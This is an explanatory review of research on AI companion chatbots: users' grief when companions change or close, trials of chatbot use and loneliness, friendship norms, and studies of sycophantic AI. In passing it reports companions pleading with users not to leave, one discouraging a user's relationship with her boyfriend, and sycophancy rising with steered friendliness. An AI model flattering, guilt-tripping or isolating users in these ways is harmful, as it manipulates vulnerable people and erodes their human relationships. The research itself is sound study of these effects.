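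When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, which gave researchers a second case. *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026 and summarised by De Freitas, compares Reddit posts from before and after this update and Replika's. Both updates caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health, and more often described their companion's persona as completely lost. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure more often showed signs of poor mental health and wanted the old version back.

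Reddit posts can't show how typical these reactions were, but given the timing, the updates probably caused much of the distress they describe. General assistants can also matter this much to some people. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people with AI companions, mostly outside specialised companion apps, and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of the public or of people they knew.

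*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and found that users often described distress at separation, depressive symptoms and grief. It also discusses *disenfranchised grief*, or grief that other people don't recognise. Someone who loses a companion may be too embarrassed to mention it, and so may not get the sympathy they could expect after a friend's death. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users organised digital funerals.

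### Hoping to get the companion back

A loss that might be reversible can be especially hard to get over. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for experiences of losing, leaving or being cut off from a companion. The search found 86,551 possible examples, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand.

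Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and model that produced it. When the replies changed, they concluded that the real companion was still there but trapped or damaged, and tried to rescue it by rewriting instructions, restoring old chats or moving to another service. One user repeatedly loaded archives of letters and conversations, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on.

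Poonsiriwong and colleagues also conclude that people who chose to leave showed more closure, which is plausible because they could pick the moment and knew the reason. But the paper's table of common patterns lists repeated attempts at fixing as a frequent response to every kind of ending, including those that users chose. People who choose to leave can also still grieve. One married man deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world and constantly thinking about it. He believed it was the right decision, but wrote that he felt empty and broken afterwards.

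### Protective changes can also hurt

Companies and regulators sometimes have good reasons to cut off people's access to companions. Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used one of its companions intensively. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but some users described it as "absolute hell". The users such a ban is meant to protect may be the most upset by it, because they depend most on their companions.

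Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in China. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (July 2026) reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced they were suspending their "AI agent features". The report appeared the day China introduced rules against emotional dependence on companions, but it did not directly attribute the suspensions to them. The rules also give users the right to copy or delete their chat histories. A suspension would immediately end the habit of someone who had confided in one of these characters every night, but it wouldn't give them anyone else to talk to.

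Distress after a change doesn't prove that the change was wrong. People who stop smoking feel worse for a while, and some users may be better off a year after losing a companion. The studies of Replika and GPT-5 looked at users' immediate reactions, so they can't show whether users were better off later. They do show that a safety measure has downsides, some of which depend on how the company carries it out.

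### What an orderly ending would involve

In early 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues knew of no major companion platform with a deliberately designed ending. The proposals below are therefore mostly untested.

The simplest safeguard is to give users notice. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots and found that uncertainty about updates and company control was one of their main difficulties. They recommend telling users about updates and giving them more control. A useful notice would explain what will change, when and why. It would also state whether the company might reverse the decision, because false hope could keep people trying to repair something that is gone. Knox and colleagues want companies to publish a plan for closure when they launch a product, so that people know the risk before they become attached.

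An export option would let users keep their history. Knox and colleagues suggest that a company should keep a closing service running until users can download their data or find an alternative. The company could also hand the service to another organisation, release the code, or take out insurance to pay for the servers. But as Hannah's case showed, a file of memories and messages would not recreate the same companion elsewhere. Some people would keep the file as a memento, while others would use it to try again to repair the companion. That choice should probably be theirs, and they should be able to delete everything instead.

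A gradual ending is harder to design. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could become more independent over time, or that its story could reach a conclusion, as with the Tamagotchis that moved out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that the user knows from the start. Other prototypes help users practise social skills for relationships with people. These designs avoid a sudden loss, but a long farewell could easily become manipulative. A companion that spent six weeks telling Hannah how much it would miss her would still be pleading with her not to leave.

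Suppose Hannah's companion is due to close at the end of June. In April, the company tells her the date and says it is final. She can download her conversations, her memory profile and the instructions that gave the companion its personality, or have them all erased. In May, the app stops sending unprompted messages and begins to suggest shorter conversations. It stays friendly and doesn't claim to be afraid or lonely. When she is upset about Joan, it helps her decide what to say and asks who else she could talk to. The company also gives users who have relied on the app in a crisis a way to reach a trained person.

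If a companion is encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should stop it that day, without giving two months' notice. The company could still explain what it had done, let people retrieve their histories safely, and offer human support from the first day. Replika's users got an abrupt change and weeks of uncertainty, neither of which was necessary to protect children.

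## What weeks of regular use do to attachment and loneliness

The people who grieved for their Replika companions were already attached to them when the company changed the app. Their posts show how painful the loss was, but not how the attachment formed or whether the companion had been doing them any good. To find that out, several teams have given a chatbot to people who didn't already rely on one and followed them for weeks. Most found that people were no less lonely at the end, and the largest trial found that they were lonelier.

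### Adjusting how friendly a chatbot is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

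The researchers wanted to vary *relationship-seeking*, which is model behaviour that invites a personal bond. Examples include simulated feelings, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They changed the model's internal calculations rather than instructing it to be more or less friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues found another list of numbers, a *steering vector*, which they could add to the activations at one of the middle layers:

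new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength and direction of the vector's effect on the model, Llama 3.1 70B. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is warm and sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal. To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

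The method worked well in tests. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example by acting more like a tool, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that participants noticed the difference between doses and that the replies still made sense.

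However, the vector also raised average scores on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. So the trial can't fully separate the effects of a chatbot that acts like a friend from those of one that agrees too much.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether people discussed their own lives or UK politics, and whether the chatbot had memory. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker than comparisons between doses.

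### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a gambler, for example, can feel driven to keep playing long after it has stopped being fun.

To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each session how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, or how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. All these ratings used scales from 0 to 100.

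In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had slowly come to find the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, at about the same rate. They never found the relationship-seeking chatbots significantly more helpful.

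Separation distress, by contrast, grew by about 2 points a week across all doses, slightly faster at the friendlier ones. It was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking chatbots. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

Separation distress grew mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness of finishing something rather than a steadily growing need. But other measures also suggest a growing need. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people rated themselves almost 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no such effect.

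The topic of conversation also mattered. These are the average differences over the month, or at its end for the intention to seek AI companionship:

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Personal topics rather than politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | no significant difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no significant difference | −4.3 |
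| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Personal conversations had a larger effect on reliance than the chatbot's manner did. That could be partly because acting on the chatbot's advice counted as reliance, and career advice is easier to act on than an argument about government policy.

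The researchers also looked at each person's trend over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They express the effect of relationship-seeking on this pattern as a *number needed to harm*:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the pattern in the exposed group − share in the comparison group)

The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones, or one additional case for every 23 people. It was about 9 percentage points more common, or one additional case for every 11 people, among those who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

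"Harm" is a strong word for this classification, which depends only on whether each trend goes up or down. It includes people who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly less keen on the chatbot. Five to ten minutes of chatbot use a day probably caused very few of them to lose sleep or avoid their friends.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye. About 44% did, although it took extra time for no extra pay. People are often polite to machines, so the single-session group is a useful comparison. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbots, but 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other doses.

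### Why a moderate dose had the largest effect

Friendlier was not always more appealing. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a dose of about +0.5. The researchers fitted curves of this form:

predicted rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For engagement and separation distress, b was positive and c and d were negative. With invented values of b = 8, c = −4 and d = −5, moving from 0 to +0.5 raises the rating by 2.4 points, because the squared and cubed terms are still small. At +1, those terms outweigh the first term, and the rating is 1 point lower than at 0.

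People may have found the friendliest chatbot excessive or uncanny because it displayed a lot of emotion and claimed experiences that software can't have. Jessie's pleas not to leave put people off in a similar way.

Ordinary chatbots were already close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. A company that chose a personality by asking people for their first impressions would probably choose a higher dose, since a friendly chatbot has its biggest advantage at first.

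### What memory added

Half the participants had a chatbot with something like a memory profile. GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and then each week's, and the software gave the chatbot these summaries with an instruction to use them. Participants with the memory feature rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those without it.

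Memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on participants' health. It mostly had no effect on attachment either, although Kirk and colleagues report that it improved some markers of the relationship. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Relationship-seeking moved these ratings by 14.5 and 11 points.

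One explanation is that a friendly manner already makes people feel that the chatbot knows them. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one rated it 13 points higher for remembering past conversations.

This result counts against the argument in *Psychiatric Times* that memory deepens emotional dependence, at least over a month. But the chatbot had at most four weeks of short conversations to remember, so the result may not apply to someone who has confided in a companion for two years and would lose that history by leaving. Memory could also affect users in ways they don't notice, for example by making advice more sycophantic.

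### Mood and health after a month

People's mood was 2.5 points better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

Relationship-seeking did not lead to better health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mostly wellbeing, anxiety and depression) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad.

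People who discussed their own lives with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did about as well as people who had only one session, whereas the politics group did slightly better than the single-session group. (The reported improvement is 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) Personal conversations may therefore have failed to help people rather than directly harmed them.

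### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In another four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

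Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole trial, and so did the time people spent socialising. But the trial had no group without AI, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups. For example, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But that analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which depended partly on their group. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can bias a randomised comparison. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

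The finding that remained is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. In the first version these associations were small, and the largest was with emotional dependence. Emotional dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants in this trial averaged between 1 and almost 28 minutes a day with the chatbot. To study more intensive use, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined OpenAI's own data. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affectionate language or requests for support, without anyone reading the conversations. They then compared some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with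 randomly chosen voice users.

Signs of emotional involvement were more common among heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. In 4,076 survey responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey may have missed many of the people the researchers most wanted to reach, because it appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode had first launched only on phones.

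If serious dependence mostly affects a few people, a trial's average can miss it. The MIT and OpenAI study had 981 participants spread over nine groups. If one user in a hundred is at risk, the study would have included about ten of them, and even a large effect on those ten would barely change the averages.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The word games control for the time spent typing on a screen.

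Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups (78 and 77 people) did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. A trial this small could easily have missed a small effect.

The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 in the games group. The difference had disappeared by the end. It's hard to say whether the stronger desire was a good sign, because the questions asked only whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now". A person could agree because Replika had encouraged them to see friends or because it had left them wanting more than it could give.

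People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, but they showed no greater change on a separate questionnaire about social health. Users' accounts of how a companion affects their friendships may therefore be unreliable.

When the researchers followed up four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group replied. Forty (62%) had kept playing the word games, while only 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. By this measure, the games were clearly more habit-forming.

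This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that not everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. But the participants had not sought one out, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which may have made it harder to bond with. A habit is also not the same as dependence. Wordle offers one puzzle a day, whereas a companion can keep replying for as long as the user keeps writing.

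Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot every day for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Over the five weeks, the daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

In the 15-minute experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a stranger did. Over two weeks, a stranger seems to do better. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had used findings from relationship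 science to design Sam as a consistently supportive friend.

Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the University of British Columbia's account of its researchers' study. The chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Sam appeared to improve students' negative moods, though, so they may well have enjoyed the conversations.

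Li suggests that Sam's users received support but missed the chance to give it. It may also matter that the students who texted a classmate could meet that person, who might become a friend, suggest lunch or introduce other people. Two weeks is long enough for that to begin.

The senior researcher, Elizabeth Dunn, pointed out that students have many opportunities to socialise, so companions might be more valuable to isolated people. Most lonely people also can't get a randomly assigned peer. If Hannah is choosing at 2 a.m. between a companion and a one-sentence journal entry, this trial suggests neither will make her less lonely in a fortnight, though the companion may cheer her up that night.

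A much larger trial found that regular conversations with AI could make people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 people. Those in the AI group enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

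This is the strongest evidence so far that AI conversations can increase loneliness, because the trial was large and compared them with ordinary life. The results for meals and time with other people are especially useful because they don't depend on how people feel about their relationships. Hannah's bad night was much like the possibility Fréget described to Osmonbekov, in which some AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

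But the control group had no daily task. Thinking about personal problems every day for a month might make some people feel worse even without AI. In the UK trial, people who discussed their own lives with a chatbot also did slightly worse than those who discussed politics with one. Researchers could test whether AI or the subject matter is responsible by repeating the French trial with a third group that writes about the same topics in a journal.

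### Cause and selection

Most people who use AI companions choose to, and they may have been lonelier than other people beforehand, so surveys of existing users are hard to interpret.

If lonely people are more likely to use companions, users could be much lonelier than non-users even if companions have no effect on loneliness. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely. Suppose 80 of the lonely people use a companion, as do 80 of the other 800. Half of the 160 users are then lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users, or 14%. In a survey, users would be three and a half times as likely as non-users to be lonely.

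Suppose companions help, and a quarter of the lonely users stop being lonely. That leaves 60 lonely users out of 160, or 38%. This is still far above 14%, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI with 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version in August 2026.

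Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, but people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The researchers found the same when they identified companionship use from users' descriptions or chat histories.

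The association between seeking companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who disclosed more. In the researchers' model, at an average level of disclosure, wellbeing was 0.28 lower among people who mainly wanted companionship than among other users. The gap grew to 0.66 at one standard deviation above average disclosure and disappeared at one standard deviation below. This result was significant only when users named companionship as their main reason, not when the researchers relied on users' descriptions of the relationship.

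Zhang and colleagues measured disclosure and wellbeing at the same time, so their study can't show that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", although Stanford (2026) reported that it did. Disclosure might make people feel worse if it replaces a conversation with someone who could help, but people in distress also have more to disclose. Of the high-disclosure conversations, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, so the people who wrote them were unlikely to report high wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues give both explanations.

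They also tested whether companionship helped people with few close relationships more than others. Those people were more likely to seek it, but its association with lower wellbeing was about the same for them as for everyone else.

Following people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They surveyed the participants four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

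The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they felt later. Both findings could be true, in which case a lonely person might turn to a chatbot and become somewhat lonelier as a result.

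Even when heavier companion use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose Hannah and Joan quarrel and stop speaking in March. Hannah uses her companion more in April, and by July she is lonely because Joan was the person who invited her to things. The quarrel caused both the heavier use and the loneliness. The same problem affects the results for heavy users in the ChatGPT trial, because adjusting for how lonely they were at the start doesn't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week.

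Random assignment solves this problem, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. But randomized trials only show what happens when people use a chatbot because a researcher asked them to. Someone who seeks out a companion may get more from it, or may find it harder to stop. Past experience probably matters too. When Hwang and colleagues gave a generic chatbot to people who already had companions, how people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. Most participants in the other trials had no such relationship.

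The trials therefore give good reason to doubt that a month of daily AI conversations reduces loneliness for typical adults. They are much less informative about people who have used a companion for years or who have nobody else.

### Which features the studies tested

We can also learn little from the trials about which features matter. Replika has memory, is always available and is agreeable, so comparing it with word games tests all three features together. If one helped and another did harm, the effects could cancel out.

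| Study | What differed between groups | Memory | Hours of access | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | Tested | Not tested | Rose with relationship-seeking |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
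| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Phang and colleagues (usage data), Zhang and colleagues, Folk and Dunn | Users chose how to use chatbots | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

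Only one of these studies tested memory on its own, and none compared people who could use a chatbot at any hour with people who couldn't. A separate three-week experiment varied how sycophantic the chatbot was.

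## What friendship norms say about disagreement and limits

Trials can measure a companion's effect on loneliness, but they can't determine how it should behave when Hannah is being unfair to Joan or is still typing at 4 a.m. People already have norms for how a friend should handle such moments, and companies encourage people to compare companions to friends. Lott and Hasselberger's *With Friends Like These* (2025) quotes Replika's maker describing it as "always ready to chat when you need an empathetic friend".

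What counts as good behaviour depends on the relationship. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it would look like a serious fault if the chatbot were a mental health screener in a wellness app.

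Earp and colleagues sort relationship norms by four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In a hierarchy, for example, a boss can give an employee orders, but not the other way around. Friends mostly owe each other care, and neither is in charge. If a company presents its software as a friend, users can reasonably expect more from it than from a tutor.

### Five norms of friendship

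The first norm is candour. In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, from around AD 100, Plutarch observes that people are easy to flatter because they already flatter themselves. Friends are pleasant too, so pleasantness doesn't identify a flatterer. Plutarch therefore suggests pretending to condemn something you used to praise. A flatterer will change their opinion to match yours, while a friend will keep their own.

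If Hannah's companion took her side, and then took Joan's when Joan described the same evening, it would fail Plutarch's test. (The *ELEPHANT* test includes a similar check.)

Plutarch also warns about fake frankness. A clever flatterer will scold a man about his haircut or his untidy house and keep quiet about how he treats his family. Real criticism takes some skill, and much of the essay is about how to give it in private, without mockery, and when the other person can use it. Someone suffering a misfortune needs comfort first. A friend who thought Hannah had been unfair could therefore wait until morning to say so.

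*Reciprocity* means that both friends give as well as receive, though they don't usually track what they owe each other. Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people expect repayment, from communal ones, in which they respond to each other's needs. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* notes that making sacrifices for a partner can bring the giver positive emotions and improve the relationship. Companion users largely miss these benefits because a chatbot has no tangible needs for them to meet.

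Friends also expect only so much of each other's time. Joan can say that it's late and she has work tomorrow without betraying Hannah. By saying so, she protects her sleep and lets Hannah know that the conversation has gone on long enough. Software doesn't get tired, and its maker may prefer long conversations. Microsoft judges its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, and the average rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

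A good friend respects the other person's other relationships. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a painter who painted cockerels badly and told his servant to chase real ones away from the picture. Flatterers likewise keep true friends away because the comparison would make the flatterers look worse. The AI companion that objected to its user's boyfriend had a similar effect, whatever caused its behaviour.

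The fifth norm is repair after conflict. *Friendships Need to Go Wrong in Order to Go Right* (2025) takes an example from the television series *Insecure*. Molly has planned a perfect birthday for her best friend, Issa. Nathan, who had ignored Issa's messages for a month, turns up with flowers, and Molly sends him away. Issa is furious when she finds out, because it was her decision whether to see him.

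Molly was trying to act for Issa's good, as friends do, but she misjudged what that was. The paper argues that close friends will inevitably make such mistakes, because they act for each other on imperfect knowledge, and that repairing the damage can leave them with more trust than before. If Molly and Issa make up, Molly will know more about which decisions to leave to Issa, and Issa will know that the friendship can survive an argument. The paper doesn't claim that every friendship needs a rupture or that every rupture deserves repair.

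### Perry's case for friction

Several of these norms involve friction, and some psychologists think people need it. The social psychologist Anat Perry made the case in a commentary on Cheng and colleagues' experiments, *In defense of social friction* (Perry, 2026). By social friction Perry means things like pushback, criticism and misunderstandings, according to TechCentral.ie. The argument runs roughly as follows:

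1. Friction with other people teaches us to take responsibility for what we do and to see things from their perspective.
2. Agreeable AI gives us feedback without this friction.
3. So the more we rely on agreeable AI for feedback, the less practice we get, and the worse we become at dealing with people.

"It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry told Scientific American in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

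The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly thinks it is healthy to experience other people's frustration, according to the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026). Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) extend the worry to work and loneliness in *Against Frictionless AI*. They think AI may relieve loneliness but also take away its role in connecting people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that loneliness, though unpleasant, can motivate people to seek company. In the same article, the psychologist Desmond Ong worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their problems to AI never learn to handle them, much as students who get AI to write their essays may not learn to write.

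Perry's conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that conversations with AI replace conversations with people. If Hannah talks to her companion but still sees Joan as often as before, she gets just as much friction. The second is that social skills fade without regular practice. This is more plausible for a 14-year-old who is still learning them than for a 50-year-old who has spent decades falling out with friends and making up.

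### When criticism helps

Research on couples suggests that the first premise is partly right. *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (Overall, Fletcher and colleagues, 2009) reports on 61 couples who were filmed discussing things they wanted to change about each other and then followed for a year. When people were direct, the conversation seemed less successful at the time, but their partners reported changing more over the year. This was true of blunt criticism and demands as well as calm, reasoned requests.

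But the effect of criticism depends on how serious the problem is. In *When "Negative" Behaviors Are Positive*, McNulty and Russell (2010) followed newlyweds and studied how they discussed their problems. Blaming and giving orders predicted a steeper fall in satisfaction among couples with minor problems, but steadier satisfaction among couples with serious ones, apparently because the serious problems were then more likely to improve.

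Sustained hostility is harmful. In *Hostile Marital Interactions, Proinflammatory Cytokine Production, and Wound Healing* (2005), Kiecolt-Glaser, Loving and colleagues gave 42 married couples small blisters and measured how fast the blisters healed. Couples who were consistently hostile in their conversations healed at about 60% of the rate of couples who were not.

These studies observed how couples already behaved, so some other difference between the couples may explain part of the results. Still, they suggest that friction is useful when it identifies a real problem the person can do something about. "You shouted at me before you asked why I was late" gives Hannah something to change, whereas "You've always been selfish" doesn't and will probably start another quarrel. A companion designed to teach people something would therefore need to notice when something was seriously wrong and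 be specific about it, but its developer would have little reason to make it harsher.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested much of the rest of the argument in five studies with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed the user's views and reasoning, with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Some participants instead talked to a challenging AI, which questioned and argued against their views.

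All three AIs used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone. Language models tend to agree even when they aren't instructed to, so the researchers had to add a second step for the neutral AI, in which a model removed leftover affirmation from each reply.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they wanted from either a close person or an AI | They valued understanding and recognition much more from people |
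| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI provided more understanding and recognition, but no more practical help |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing the problem with someone close | After the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to be understood |
| 4 | 1,364 | Talked to one of the three AIs for three weeks, or to none | The sycophantic group was less satisfied with real social contact than the neutral group |
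| 5 | 500 | Briefly tried all three AIs and chose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

In the three-week study, people had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval could do more harm in these conversations than in a chat about dinner, so everyday use might have a smaller effect.

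People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

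Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, mainly because people felt better understood by the AI. They did not feel significantly less understood by other people. In the researchers' model, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but couldn't randomly assign how understood they felt.

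People felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

The satisfaction result has other weaknesses. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory. They asked about it only in the weekly surveys, which the group with no AI didn't take. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the sycophantic AI made people less satisfied than usual or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

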